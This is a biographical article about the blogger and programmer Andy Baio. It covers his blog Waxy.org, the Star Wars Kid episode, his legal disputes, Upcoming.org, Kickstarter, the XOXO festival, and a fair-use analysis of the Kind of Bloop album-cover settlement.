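# Andy Baio: Waxy.org, Upcoming, Kickstarter, XOXO and the Kind of Bloop dispute

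## Waxy.org and Baio's reporting on internet culture

Andy Baio (born 1977) is an American writer and programmer who lives in Portland, Oregon. Since 2002 he has run Waxy.org, a blog about internet culture, online communities and copyright.

Baio's blog came before his ventures, according to the outline on his site's *About Me* page. In 2003 he launched Upcoming.org, a shared calendar of events. He sold it to Yahoo in 2005, left the company in 2007 and reopened the site in 2017, four years after Yahoo had shut it. In 2008 he began advising Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, where many small pledges pay for a project before the work is made. He became its first chief technology officer the next year. In 2009 he also produced *Kind of Bloop*, a Miles Davis tribute album of chiptune, which is music made with, or in imitation of, the sound chips of old computers and game consoles. In *Kind of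 Screwed*, Baio (2011) recounts the copyright claim over the album's cover, which he settled in 2010. With Andy McMillan he founded XOXO, a Portland festival for artists who work online, which ran from 2012 to 2019 and once more in 2024. Skittish, a virtual venue where visitors ran around as cartoon animals, opened in 2021 and closed at the end of 2022. His later posts on copying discuss the use of artists' work to train AI. The blog was still active in November 2026.

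### How the blog works

Waxy.org has two parts, the simpler of which is a running list of links. Each entry is a headline that links to somebody else's page, usually followed by a dash and a few words of comment. In *Waxy Links* (2003), a December entry for an article about the future of adventure games has the comment "is the genre dead?" The format has hardly changed since. Baio's *Maria Tomazou made a film in Excel* (2026), posted on 5 November, consists of a link to the film, one quoted line and a credit to Colossal, the art blog where he found it.

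In May 2002, Baio (2002) was writing longer posts on small subjects such as spam filtering and a forgotten sequel to a favourite video game. Over time these posts became more like reporting, with a programmer's interest in how things were built. In June 2011, for example, he published an interview with the anonymous maker of Telehack, a game that imitates the computer networks of the 1980s, with more than 24,000 simulated machines to connect to. With the help of the writer Paul Ford, Baio held the interview inside the game, using its own messaging command. He asked what language it ran on (Perl), which part was hardest to get right, and how one person had reconstructed so many vanished computers. He also asked why the maker stayed anonymous. The maker had a day job, had built the game for a son, and did not want to expose the boy to a larger internet. Baio did not press further or publish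 a name.

Baio has also published quick investigations. In December 2019 an artist called Nana suspected that bots were searching Twitter for phrases like "I want this on a shirt", copying the pictures they referred to and selling them on T-shirts without permission. Nana posted an image and asked followers to reply with the phrase. Dozens did, and within hours a bot answered with a link. Baio published the story the next day in *How Artists on Twitter Tricked Spammy T-Shirt Stores* (2019).

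In Uses This' *Andy Baio*, an interview from around the same time, Baio described finding such things through hundreds of RSS feeds (automatic notices of new posts on a site), a couple of dozen newsletters and a set of Twitter lists. He had also written a tool, Belong.io, that collected and ranked links posted by some 2,000 Twitter users. It favoured short, simple web addresses, in what he calls a naive attempt to rank projects above blog posts.

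In his tenth-anniversary post, which kottke.org quoted in *Happy tenth birthday, waxy.org!*, Baio explained why he still kept a blog after most of this activity had moved to social networks. He wrote that Twitter was too short for some things, too impermanent for most, and no substitute for "a permanent home that belongs to you". He also argued that anyone with something original to say could get attention more easily than before, because fewer individuals were writing at length while the number of possible readers grew. *Waxy.org hasn’t just influenced the Internet, it’s put a dent in it* (Silicon Florist, 2012) quotes his statement in the same post that the decision to write regularly "changed my entire life". His own projects later gave the argument about ownership some support. Belong.io ended when Twitter cut off its free data access in April 2023, while the blog's posts from 2002 are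 still on his site.

Baio later told Moreale, in *Andy Baio*, an interview for the People and Blogs series, that he had been writing on Waxy.org for 25 years. He was rounding up slightly, since the blog turned ten in April 2012 and will not turn 25 until April 2027. He recommended that newcomers read two lists of his favourite posts, one for each of the blog's first two decades.

### The Star Wars Kid

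Baio's care over the Telehack maker's family contrasts with his handling of a home video eight years earlier. According to Know Your Meme's *Star Wars Kid*, he posted two versions of the video on his site on 29 April 2003. The first showed a Canadian teenager alone, acting out a fight with a light sabre. In the second, somebody had added computer-generated effects. Students at the boy's school had already put the video online, but it became known by the name Baio gave the file, "Star_Wars_Kid.wmv".

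His server then became one of the main places to watch the video. Boing Boing (2003) reported that the server had sent out about three terabytes of data by mid-May. Baio later published an analysis of his server records for that month, and Gizmodo highlighted its finding that more than half a million people had watched the video on his site in a single day.

Readers wanted to know who the boy was. According to a 2003 news report, which a user copied to the forum Apolyton, somebody who had the teenager's telephone number contacted Baio. The teenager was not fluent in English, so Baio asked a French-speaking friend, the San Francisco blogger Jish Mukerji, to call him. Mukerji published the interview, and the rush of visitors crashed his server.

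The two bloggers also asked their readers for money to buy the boy a present. Early on, about 100 people gave almost $1,000. According to Know Your Meme, the final total was $4,334.44 from more than 400 donors, which paid for an iPod and a gift certificate for an electronics shop.

The ridicule continued despite the donors' goodwill, and other readers had posted some of it in the comments on Waxy.org. Leijon (2022) writes in *A look back at the Star Wars Kid* that Ghyslain Raza, the teenager in the video, had become for a time one of the most famous people on the planet and hated it. Baio took the videos down once he saw how they were affecting Raza, but remixes were already circulating on several humour sites. Raza turned down nearly every interview request for almost two decades. In a post quoted by Boing Boing (2022), Baio noted that the one exception before the 2022 documentary was an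 interview with a French-Canadian journal on the tenth anniversary.

In the documentary, *Star Wars Kid: The Rise of the Digital Shadows*, Raza reflects on the episode and meets Baio, among others. The National Film Board of Canada's *The documentary Star Wars Kid* (2022) announced it for 31 March of that year. LADbible (2022) reports that Baio says of his part in the film, "I can't diminish it." Baio published his own account around the release, and Ingram reproduces a good part of it in *In the Shadow of the Star Wars Kid*. "I regret ever posting it," Baio wrote, adding that it had been obvious from the start that nobody was meant to see the video, and that hosting it without consent was wrong in a way he could not see in his twenties, one year into blogging. He apologised to Raza in person, and Raza accepted.

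Mathieu Fournier, who directed the National Film Board of Canada's *Star Wars Kid*, considers Baio's part larger than that of the students who uploaded the video. In an interview for the film, he calls what the students did ordinary schoolyard harassment, whereas Baio stands for "consumers of web culture who share without thinking". The server records support Fournier on scale, but they can't show how far the video would have spread without Baio, since an edited version already existed when he posted it and other large sites picked it up within weeks. Tracking down the boy, however, was Baio and Mukerji's choice. On his *About Me* page, Baio still mentions, without further comment, that he found and named the Star Wars Kid.

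### The Grey Album, Bill Cosby and other legal threats

Hosting other people's files also brought Baio letters from lawyers. In early 2004, the producer Danger Mouse (Brian Burton) released *The Grey Album*, which set the vocals from Jay-Z's *The Black Album* to music sampled from the Beatles' White Album. He asked none of the rights holders for permission and pressed only a few thousand copies. Baio says he was the first to put the album on the web and the first to get a cease-and-desist letter for it.

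In *Stop the music* (2004), the Los Angeles Times reported that February that EMI, the record company that controlled the Beatles' recordings, had written to Danger Mouse and to outlets selling the album. The newspaper doubted that this would stop the album from spreading. Danger Mouse complied, but on "Grey Tuesday", later that month, a group of websites posted the album in protest. The legal position was complicated because a recording and the song on it are separate properties. In *Grey Tuesday* (2004), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, counted as many as five sets of rights in the album: the recordings and the compositions on each of the two source albums, and possibly Danger Mouse's own rights in the result.

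EMI wrote to the protesters too but later backed down, according to *THE GREY ALBUM LEGAL BATTLE SUMMARIZED*, published by Illegal Art, which was among those EMI had threatened. Sony/ATV, which held rights in the Beatles' songs, then sent a takedown notice to the protesters' internet provider. The dispute didn't hurt Danger Mouse's career. About two years after he made the album, the Los Angeles Times' *No ‘Grey’ area for Danger Mouse* reported his Grammy nomination for producer of the year.

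Baio's dispute with Bill Cosby also shows how he handles such a letter. *House of Cosbys* was a web cartoon by Justin Roiland about a fan who clones the comedian many times, each clone with its own special power. Cosby's lawyers threatened Channel 101, the site that carried it, and the cartoon came down. Baio put copies on Waxy.org, where he was also hosting a complete Cosby comedy album as a tribute.

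In a letter of 2 March 2006, Cosby's lawyer objected to both the album and the cartoon. The Digital Media Law Project's *Cosby v. Baio* (2007) describes a copyright claim over the album and a claim that the cartoon violated Cosby's right of publicity, a person's right to control how others exploit their name, voice and likeness. Baio responded publicly within a day. He wrote that Cosby was within his rights over the album, and removed it, but said he would keep the cartoon up. He argued that it was satire of a public figure, protected by the First Amendment, and that the publicity claim covered only unauthorised commercial use and not "a work of art or entertainment". Gruber (2006) quotes a blunter part of the reply: "their legal bullying isn't going to work." Baio also complained of a double standard, since television shows and magazines had parodied Cosby for years.

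Cosby's side seems to have let the matter drop. The Digital Media Law Project found nothing new when it checked in 2008 and 2009, and its entry describes the cartoon as still on Baio's site. No court ruled on Baio's reading of the law, so the episode is weaker evidence of who was right than of a blogger's ability to keep disputed material online by publicly refusing to remove it.

In *About Me*, Baio says he has "fought off" legal threats from the Beatles, Queen, United Comics and Cosby. The Cosby claim is about half true, because he took the album down. He names one exception himself, the dispute over the *Kind of Bloop* cover, in which he paid.

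### Naming the supercut

Baio coined the word "supercut" in a post about a fan's montage of nearly every "What?" in the television drama *Lost*. The Daily Dot's *5 of the best supercuts on YouTube* dates the post to 11 April 2008. The montage made him think of a whole class of videos in which an "obsessive-compulsive superfan" collects every instance of a phrase, action or cliché from a show, film or game and joins them into one video. "For lack of a better name, let's call them supercuts," he wrote, in a passage that Moving Image Source's *Compilation Nation* reproduces.

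Baio named a form that others were already making, but it was obscure enough that Rebecca Tushnet, a law scholar who follows fan culture, had never heard of it as a genre. Three weeks after Baio's post, Tushnet (2008) wrote in *Things I have watched with interest* that the post pretty much summed it up, and called the "fanboy" in its title an interesting choice of label.

Baio kept adding videos to the post, which held nearly 150 by 2011. That May, he worked with the artist Michael Bell-Smith at a New York event that pairs artists with technologists and gives them a day to make something. They made Supercut.org, a supercut composed entirely of other supercuts, with a way to shuffle through the sources. In *Andy Baio on Making*, Baio calls supercuts "Internet folk art". In November, Battelle Media (2011) quoted his announcement of a new version of the site, which had become an archive anyone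 could browse. He told The Daily Dot that a really good supercut brings out a cliché or habit that viewers had not noticed was so common.

Videos kept disappearing from the Supercut.org archive as their makers deleted them or hosts removed them over copyright. Baio took the site offline at the end of 2015 after someone hacked his server, and revived it five years later, according to Wynne's *Supercut.org has been given a refresh*. The word "supercut" remained in use, and the singer Lorde released a song with that title in 2017.

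### Twenty years of leaked Oscar films

Baio's yearly survey of pirated Oscar nominees is the most systematic work on the blog. Before the Academy Awards, studios send voters advance copies of the nominated films, known as screeners, and for years these copies appeared on file-sharing networks. Baio recorded which nominees had leaked, when, and from what kind of source. The data go back to 2003, and by 2012 his spreadsheet covered 310 films.

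Baio's figures were first used to challenge the film studios' claim that most piracy began with people filming cinema screens with camcorders. In *Pirating the 2009 Oscars*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2009) cited the figures to show that virtually all the nominees had leaked, and that almost all of those leaks came from the studios' own screeners.

Screener leaks then began to decline. In 2012 Baio wrote that the MPAA, the studios' trade body, seemed to be winning its fight against them, and asked why (quoted in Silicon Florist, 2012). The later editions make the victory look much smaller. The figures below come from *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* on kottke.org, Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*, the screenwriter John August and TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*, all reporting Baio's data.

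| Awards year | Nominees leaked as screeners | Wider count of leaks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2004 | 89% | – | Techdirt |
| 2010 | 41% by nomination day | – | *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* |
| 2011 | 38% by nomination day | 66%, counting shop DVDs | *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* |
| 2015 | 33% | 34 of 36 films, in some form | Techdirt |
| 2016 | – | 97%, in DVD quality or better | August |
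| 2021 | under 10% | 100%, in high quality | TorrentFreak |
| 2022 | three films | 88%, in high quality, weeks before the ceremony | TorrentFreak |

The rows differ in what they count and when, so small differences between them mean little, but the two columns still clearly diverge. If better screener security had been limiting piracy overall, the wider count should have fallen too, but it stayed near the top of its range.

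According to August's summary, Baio explains that pirates need only one good copy of a film. Nobody bothers with a DVD-quality screener once a high-definition version is out, so leakers race to be first. In 2016 the median nominee leaked nine days after release. Streaming then shortened the wait. More than half of the 2022 nominees had premiered on a streaming service, TorrentFreak notes, and pirates can generally copy such a film the day it appears. A screener is still worth leaking when it comes well before the release, as with *The Power of the Dog*, which reached pirate sites in September 2021 and was released on 1 December.

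## Upcoming.org, Kickstarter and the XOXO festival

### Upcoming.org

Baio's first idea for an events site was called Meaty. Weekly dinners with friends in Los Angeles had made him want to help like-minded people find each other offline. He spent months on the site, then scrapped it when Meetup launched with much the same purpose. Engadget's *Surviving Yahoo* (2014) says his second idea came about because he kept hearing about events and then forgetting them. Friendster, an early social network, was growing fast, but people used it to socialise, not to plan where to go. Baio decided to combine a friends list with a calendar.

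Baio built Upcoming.org in four months of evenings and weekends, while working for a financial website, and opened it in September 2003. Users added the events, and could mark the ones they were watching or going to and see what their friends had marked. Baio did not try to make the listings complete. He considered this an advantage, because an event appeared only if at least one person had cared enough to add it. For the first two years he banned users from promoting their own events. In 2004, when he no longer had time to run the site alone, he invited two friends, Gordon Luk and Leonard Lin, to join as co-founders. They helped him add tags and private events.

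Yahoo bought Upcoming in October 2005. It had bought the photo-sharing site Flickr that March, and Caterina Fake, one of Flickr's founders, was looking for other projects to bring in. The sale gave Baio a chance to work on Upcoming full-time with a large company's resources.

The usual figure for the price is $2 million, which Engadget credits to Wired UK. Engadget adds that Baio declined to discuss the sum because of a non-disclosure agreement. Search Engine Land's *Andy Baio To Leave Yahoo/Upcoming*, written two years after the sale, calls the price undisclosed. In a 2013 post quoted by VentureBeat, Baio wrote that it was small but seemed fair. That description is consistent with $2 million, but the figure depends on Wired's reporting.

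The first two years at Yahoo went well. Vince Maniago, a former product manager for Upcoming, told Engadget that the site had 20,000 to 60,000 registered users when Yahoo bought it. At its peak it had nearly 10 million users a month and 10,000 new events a day. The two user figures can't be used to calculate growth, because the first counts people with accounts and the second counts visitors, many of whom presumably came through Yahoo's search results. Yahoo's audience was also a poor match for Upcoming's. Somebody who searched Yahoo for San Francisco events might find a pillow fight or a small meeting of web developers, and Baio could imagine the typical Yahoo user being baffled.

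Baio left Yahoo in November 2007, when his two-year contract ended. In his farewell post, which Social Media Today quotes, he wrote that Waxy.org had gone into "cryogenic sleep" after the sale and that he missed writing and coding there. The post was friendly towards Yahoo, but by 2013 he was calling the sale "a horrible mistake".

Luk and Lin left soon after Baio. By his account, Yahoo then stripped out the social features, let spam spread and relied more and more on listings from paid providers. A leaked company slide later showed Upcoming among the products Yahoo wanted to close or merge.

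On 18 April 2013 Yahoo announced that it would shut Upcoming on 30 April. The notice, which Archive Team's *Yahoo! Upcoming* reproduces, pointed users to instructions for downloading their own information, but Yahoo had no plan to keep the public record of past events. Baio tried to copy the pages himself, but after the first few, Yahoo's servers began sending him blank ones. Archive Team, a volunteer group that copies websites before they disappear, divided the job among dozens of people and finished in three days. The group says its copy is 3,500 gigabytes, while Baio later wrote that it was more than 35 terabytes, about ten times as much. Compression could account for some of the difference, but neither Baio nor the group explains it.

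Before the closure, Baio asked Yahoo several times to sell him the domain and the data, without success. About a year after the closure, the domain came up for auction, someone he knew from Yahoo intervened, and Baio got it back for a nominal fee. He had been turning down requests to rebuild the site because he had already built it once and thought someone else could try, but nobody had.

Baio asked Upcoming's old users to pay for its revival. His Kickstarter campaign opened on 7 May 2014 and, as the Portland Mercury reported, reached its $30,000 goal in 90 minutes. It raised $104,983 from 1,787 backers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Upcoming.Org Prepares Comeback after Successful Kickstarter Campaign*. Baio promised not to sell the site again. He said he felt guilty because users had trusted him and he had made a bad call. He had not foreseen, he said, how "giving up ownership sells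 the community instead".

Baio did not expect the new Upcoming to become large. He told Engadget that events make a poor basis for a fast-growing company because a listing interests only people in the right city and is useless once the date has passed. He imagined a small independent business that grew slowly, with income from patrons and from organisers who paid to promote an event.

Baio hoped to finish by spring 2015, but the work took two years longer. Laughing Squid reproduces his announcement of 31 March 2017 that the site was back, and Gruber quotes a note on the site thanking the backers for their "infinite patience". Baio had rewritten the software from scratch. VentureBeat found the new site far from complete. People could log in with a Twitter account and add events, but they could not yet search or use the original's main attraction, following other users.

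More than seven million archived Upcoming events returned to their original web addresses, so links that had been dead for four years worked again. Baio calls Upcoming the first major website that its original owner has restored from Archive Team's data. The site appears to be still running in 2026. His *About Me* page records the end of several other projects but mentions no second closure for Upcoming. It is unclear how many people still use the site.

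### Kickstarter

Baio used the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to pay for Upcoming's return. On Kickstarter, a project's creator sets a funding goal and a deadline, and the company charges backers only if pledges reach the goal in time. This means the creator does not have to deliver a project with only part of the budget. In 2012 Kickstarter kept 5% of the money from successful projects, and payment processing took another 3–5%.

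Baio told Willamette Week in 2012 that the condition came from the concert business. Perry Chen, who had the original idea, wanted to put on a show in New Orleans in 2001 but disliked having to pay for everything before he knew whether anybody would come. If he could sell tickets first, and cancel without charging anyone if too few sold, he would avoid that risk.

Baio met Chen and his co-founders, Charles Adler and Yancey Strickler, in 2008, when they were struggling to build the site. He began advising them and joined the board that September. On his *About Me* page, Baio says he helped them choose the programming tools the site would run on, hire the technical team and launch the site. He also says he suggested spelling the name "Kickstarter" when the founders were using "Kickstartr".

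Baio is the only source for all of these claims. His job titles have better support, since local and national outlets regularly describe him as Kickstarter's former chief technology officer, but a title doesn't show who made a particular decision. Apart from the name, he claims only to have helped with decisions.

After Kickstarter launched in 2009, Baio recruited employees, persuaded people to try the site, and ran one of its first projects, the album *Kind of Bloop*. He became chief technology officer in July 2009. In November 2010 he left for Expert Labs, a nonprofit that tried to bring the public's knowledge into government policy, and went back to advising Kickstarter. Silicon Florist (2014) called him a current adviser when he launched the Upcoming campaign, and he says he has remained one ever since.

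Kickstarter grew much faster than its founders had expected. Dash (2012), in *XOXO*, took notes on a talk that Strickler gave that September. By then, creators had launched 70,901 projects, and 29,544 of them had succeeded, with $302 million in funding. The success rate was 44%, against an early estimate of 5%, and the company had only 40 employees. Baio had stepped down almost two years before the talk, so the figures describe a company he helped to start but don't measure how much he contributed to its growth.

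In October 2018 Baio and Andy McMillan, his partner in the XOXO festival, announced that they would take over Drip, a service for funding creators that Kickstarter had bought two years earlier. They set up a separate company with seed money from Kickstarter, but closed it in mid-2019, before it had launched, and returned the remaining money. They had found no way to sustain the business without putting the creators who would depend on it at too much risk.

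### The first XOXO

For years Baio had enjoyed South by Southwest Interactive, the technology festival in Austin, Texas. He told Willamette Week that as it grew, marketing and business people crowded out the people who made things, until he could no longer find those he had come to see. He also thought that artists were in an unusually good position in 2012, because they could reach an audience without a record label, studio or publisher. One of his examples was *Indie Game: The Movie*, whose makers raised the budget on Kickstarter, organised their own screenings, sold the film from their own website and kept full ownership of it. Baio wanted to bring people like that together.

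McMillan had been thinking along similar lines. He ran Build, a design conference in Belfast, and had organised it three times, whereas Baio had never organised anything for more than 50 people. Together they used Kickstarter as Chen had first intended, to sell tickets to an event that would go ahead only if enough people bought them. They set a goal of $125,000 and priced conference passes at $400. "If it came up short, we'd walk away," Baio wrote in an announcement that Boing Boing (2012) reproduced.

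All 400 passes sold in under 50 hours that May. Other supporters paid $25 for the videos, or $100 for the videos and a package of crafts, which brought the total to about $175,000 before fees. XOXO's *Attendee Guide* says that no other event has raised as much on Kickstarter. Many of the buyers already knew Kickstarter well. By Strickler's count, the festival's 735 backers had together supported 5,574 projects.

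Much of the money went into the venue, a former industrial laundry in southeast Portland. Baio thought the city's convention centre had no character. The laundry had character, but it lacked a stage, lighting, an internet connection and bathrooms, so the organisers had to bring in or build them all.

The programme reflected Baio's dislikes as a conference-goer. Talks ran one at a time, so everyone heard the same ones. There were no panels, because he thought they made interesting people boring, and no audience questions, because somebody always used them to promote a website. Attendees could buy the speakers a beer in the evening instead, and nearly all the speakers stayed for the whole festival. Three companies contributed as "patrons". They got passes for their staff and a mention in the guide and on the homepage, but no time on stage. The market and evening events, with films, games and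 music, were open to people without a pass.

### Who could afford to go

The reviewer for Boing Boing (2012) loved almost everything about the first festival, including the portable toilets, but objected to the ticket price and thought the audience was too male. Tickets were $400, which was cheap by the standards of technology conferences, but many artists had said it was too much for them. The reviewer first guessed that there were six or seven men for every woman. Baio replied that about 65% were men, and the reviewer agreed after checking the attendee list. The Portland Mercury wrote that only the "super-rich" could afford a ticket, but it also recommended the free events around the city.

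Baio defended the price by saying that he and McMillan had budgeted for everything they wanted to do and would not compromise on the venue. He accepted the criticism of the audience more readily. A few months later he wrote that he wanted a better balance of age, gender and race, and did not want to run an event for the same 400 people every year. But bringing in new people meant making the festival bigger, and much of its appeal came from being small.

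For 2013 the organisers introduced a survey and a lottery, which XOXO describes as a way of managing demand. The survey also helped them turn away people who mainly wanted to sell things to other attendees, and by 2014 they were using the process to make the audience more diverse. But the price went up, and a full pass cost $500 from 2013 onwards. The organisers responded to the complaint most directly in 2018, when they gave more than 20% of passes free to people with little money.

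In 2012 many XOXO speakers described how they had escaped the old gatekeepers, while later speakers were more likely to discuss burnout, harassment or not having enough money. Baio has said that the conference is mainly about "the emotional experience of being an artist or creator on the internet" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The talks left out practical advice because a cartoonist and a programmer would have little use for the same tips.

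### The workspace and the last festivals

In February 2016 Baio and McMillan opened the Outpost, a 13,000-square-foot shared workspace in Portland's Central Eastside. Its 85 members paid what they could reasonably afford. It held regular events and had a podcast studio in a 1967 Airstream trailer. Rents were rising, and the Outpost closed on 31 December 2016. The podcast studio carried on as Stream PDX, and some members set up a workspace of their own.

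The closure came at an awkward time, because the organisers had already cancelled the 2017 festival, partly to concentrate on the Outpost. XOXO returned in 2018 at a much larger venue, the Veterans Memorial Coliseum, with more than 2,300 people, about twice as many as before. The singer Lizzo performed unannounced at the closing party. In 2019 the festival returned to its previous venue, Revolution Hall, with about 1,200 people. Baio describes each festival as the result of "nine months of anxiety", but he calls 2019 the most relaxed and enjoyable of the seven he had run by then.

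The pandemic then stopped the festival for five years. Baio had always run smaller projects alongside the large ones, such as Playfic (2012), a site where people write and share text adventures in their browsers, and Belong.io, a link collector that he used every day but few others knew about. During the break he built Skittish, an animal-themed venue for online events, with a grant from a fund for new ways to pay for the web. He closed it when demand for virtual events fell.

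The eighth and last XOXO took place from 22 to 24 August 2024. In XOXO's *One Last Time, With Feeling* (2024), the organisers called cost the most consistent barrier to attending and cut the price of a pass to $250. To afford this, they reduced the conference to one day with ten speakers and asked long-standing friends of the festival for contributions. Everyone in the theatre had to wear a mask, and the organisers planned to show the talks in an open tent for people who preferred to stay outside.

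In *XOXO in Portland looks back on years of connection for online community* (Hazel, 2024), Baio gave several reasons for stopping the festival. Sponsors had come to provide a third of its revenue, but many had since cut their budgets, and the organisers were finding fewer companies they were willing to work with. Repeating the 2019 festival would have added several hundred dollars to the price of a pass. Running a festival during a pandemic, in a region with seasonal wildfires, was also complicated, and he and McMillan felt they had said much of what they wanted to say.

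But the organisers say they began winding the festival down after the 2019 edition and planned to hold the last one in September 2020. They made that decision before the pandemic and the later fall in sponsorship, so neither can explain it. Of the reasons Baio gave Hazel, the feeling that they had said what they wanted to say fits that timing best.

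## The Kind of Bloop cover and the settlement with Jay Maisel

Baio's 2009 album *Kind of Bloop* is a chiptune version of Miles Davis's 1959 album *Kind of Blue*. Five musicians made it, and Baio raised the money on Kickstarter. In *Kind of Screwed*, Baio writes that he liked the contrast between the subdued emotion of Davis's album and the cold, mechanical sound of old video games. He wanted to find out whether chiptune artists could make something warm and improvised with what a 1980s console could play. He licensed the songs from Davis's publisher and gave all the profits from the fundraiser to the musicians.

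Baio wanted the original album cover redrawn as pixel art, which is made of visible coloured squares, like the graphics in early video games. He tried to draw it himself, failed several times and asked a friend to do it. The original cover is a photograph of Davis by Jay Maisel, a well-known New York photographer. Baio did not get a licence from Maisel, and writes that he never thought the cover art would be an issue.

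### From the first letter to the settlement

Maisel's lawyers wrote to Baio in February 2010. They objected to the pixel art, which he had used on the album and elsewhere, and to a thank-you video that showed the original cover. They demanded either statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringement plus legal fees, or Maisel's actual losses and all of Baio's profits from the photograph. Statutory damages are set by law, and a copyright owner can claim them without proving a loss, which mattered because Maisel would have struggled to show that a small chiptune album had cost him much. The lawyers also demanded $25,000 for violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law on digital copying.

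In a July 2011 comment, which a reader copied to the photography blog A Photo Editor, Baio said he had immediately taken the artwork offline, apologised and explained that he had made only 300 albums. Maisel's lawyers replied that the apology "does not unring the bell of your infringement". They offered to settle for $75,000 and repeated that they would sue within ten days, so Baio hired a lawyer to negotiate.

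In September 2010, after seven months of argument, Baio paid Maisel $32,500 and gave up the right to use the artwork. In return, he insisted on being free to discuss the case. He published his account on 23 June 2011, after lawyers for both men had reviewed it.

Retellings often misdate the settlement to 2011, the year it was disclosed. Another common error is to say that Maisel sued Baio. This claim appears in American University Library's *Copyright Settlement of the Day*, kottke.org's *Andy Baio was sued for Kind of Bloop* and PetaPixel's *Copyright Infringement and the Culture of Suing Artists Into Submission* (2013). Baio describes a threatened lawsuit, and Techdirt's *Kind Of Blue* (2011) also says that Maisel's lawyers threatened him.

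### The argument over fair use

Baio believed that the cover was fair use. Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that allows some uses of protected work without permission. Courts decide each case separately, and weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
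4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

The two sides disagreed mainly about the purpose and character of the use, particularly whether the pixel art was transformative. A transformative use gives the original a new purpose, meaning or message, which counts in favour of fair use. Baio argued that the cover raised the same question as the music, in this case whether pixel art could capture the "artistic essence" of the photograph with a fraction of its resolution and colours. He said that the picture commented on the original and sent a new message. He compared it with a Jeff Koons painting that used part of a fashion photograph without permission. In 2006 an appeals court ruled for Koons, partly because the painting added "new expression, meaning, or message".

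Terry Hart, a lawyer who writes the blog Copyhype (2011), made the most careful case against Baio. Copyright owners have the exclusive right to make derivative works, such as a film of a novel or a translation. Nearly all derivative works add something new, so novelty alone can't make a use fair. Hart argued that courts look for a different purpose, and that Baio had copied cover art to use as cover art. Baio knew that an 8-bit version of a Davis song needs a licence, and Hart considered the cover picture its visual equivalent.

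Hart also thought Baio had misread the Koons case. The court stressed that Koons was commenting on the mass media, in a work for a German gallery, while the photographer had been working for a fashion magazine. Koons had not claimed that his use was transformative merely because he had turned a photograph into a painting. He had lost an earlier case over a sculpture he copied from another photograph, although he said the sculpture had a quite different meaning.

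Whether the use was commercial was also disputed. Doug Menuez, a photographer who defended Maisel in *A Copyright Manifesto*, objected that Baio's argument omitted the fact that he was selling the album. Menuez added that the picture had helped to publicise Kickstarter, from which Baio stood to profit. Techdirt's *Andy Baio On The New Prohibition Created By Copyright* includes "non-commercial" among Baio's reasons for thinking the use fair. Giving the profits to the musicians may show that Baio wasn't trying to get rich from the album, but he was still selling it.

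Menuez also accused Baio of bad faith. He said that Baio telephoned Maisel's studio after putting the image online in May 2009 and, when the studio manager asked what he wanted the photograph for, answered vaguely that he would like to buy a print someday. Menuez does not say how he knows this, and Baio's post does not mention a call. A Photo Editor repeats the claim that Baio called without asking for a licence, and counts it against him under the first fair-use factor. Menuez also suspected that Baio had licensed the songs but not the photograph because a photographer would be cheaper to fight than a record label.

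Fred Benenson, a friend of Baio's, offered a less sinister explanation in Rhizome's *Comment*. A compulsory licence lets anyone record a new version of a published song by paying a set rate, whether or not the songwriter approves, but there is no such licence for photographs. Baio told Benenson that he would have bought one for the photograph "in a heartbeat" if one had existed. This counters the suspicion that he was unwilling to pay, but it doesn't explain why he didn't ask Maisel for permission, since he learned only during the dispute that Maisel would have refused.

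On the nature of the work, Baio conceded that the photograph was creative, but argued that it was mainly documentary and that Maisel had published it long before. Both points help a fair use defence, since the law protects creative and unpublished work more strongly. A Photo Editor replied that courts had protected creative photographs of real people for over a century. That is true, but it shows only that Maisel had a copyright, which Baio did not deny.

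Baio's weakest argument concerned the amount he took. He said that the illustration's resolution was so low that it contained few of the elements copyright protects in a photograph, and that courts "routinely" allow the use of whole images. Hart listed the elements that courts have protected, such as pose, arrangement, angle, lighting and colouring, and found it hard to name one that the pixel art had not copied. Hart added that if Baio were right, he would not need a fair use defence, because a picture that takes too little of the original does not infringe. On the claim that courts "routinely" allow the use of whole images, Hart cited Barton Beebe's survey of fair use opinions from 1978 to 2005, in which courts found fair use in 27.3% of the 99 opinions where the defendant had taken the whole work.

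Baio argued that the cover did not harm the market for the photograph, because nobody would buy a blocky picture for computer enthusiasts instead. He added that Maisel had lost no licence fee, because Maisel had told his lawyer that he would never have granted a licence. The lawyer described Maisel as "a purist when it comes to his photography" who felt violated when he found the picture pixellated.

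A Photo Editor countered that courts also consider potential markets, including the market for derivative works, and that an owner who refuses now may later agree. Maisel's refusal therefore helps Baio less than it first seems to. It suggests that the album did no immediate financial harm, but copyright also gives an owner the right to refuse a license.

The rebuttal on A Photo Editor relied heavily on a recent ruling by Judge Deborah Batts against the artist Richard Prince, who had used Patrick Cariou's photographs. Batts required a new work to comment on the original to be transformative. In 2013 an appeals court rejected that requirement and found that most of Prince's works were fair use, so for some years the law looked better for Baio than his critics had said.

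### Why he paid

Baio settled because it was "the least expensive option available". He told Gizmodo, in *Kind of A Dick Move*, that an average copyright case with less than $1 million at stake cost $310,000 to litigate. Gizmodo puts his legal fees at $10,000 to $15,000, so the settlement and fees together cost him between $42,500 and $47,500. Winning in court at the average cost would have been about seven times as expensive, unless the judge had ordered Maisel to pay his fees.

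But the Electronic Frontier Foundation offered to defend Baio for free and thought he had a strong case, according to Patricia Aufderheide's *Why Andy Baio's 'Kind of Bloop' Copyright Case Shouldn't Dissuade Fair Use* (2013). That would have removed the largest cost, though he would still have faced years of litigation and, as Techdirt notes, significant expenses.

He might also have lost. The $150,000 maximum applies only to wilful infringement. Otherwise the maximum is $30,000 per work, slightly less than Baio paid. But a court can also order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees, which after a full trial might have been much larger than the damages.

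Settling could have been the cheaper choice even if Baio was confident of winning. Suppose that losing would have cost him $175,000, the sum of the two figures in the lawyers' letter. Even with free lawyers and no expenses, paying $32,500 to settle was the better bet if he thought his chance of losing was above about 19%. If losing also meant paying Maisel's legal fees, that threshold would be lower.

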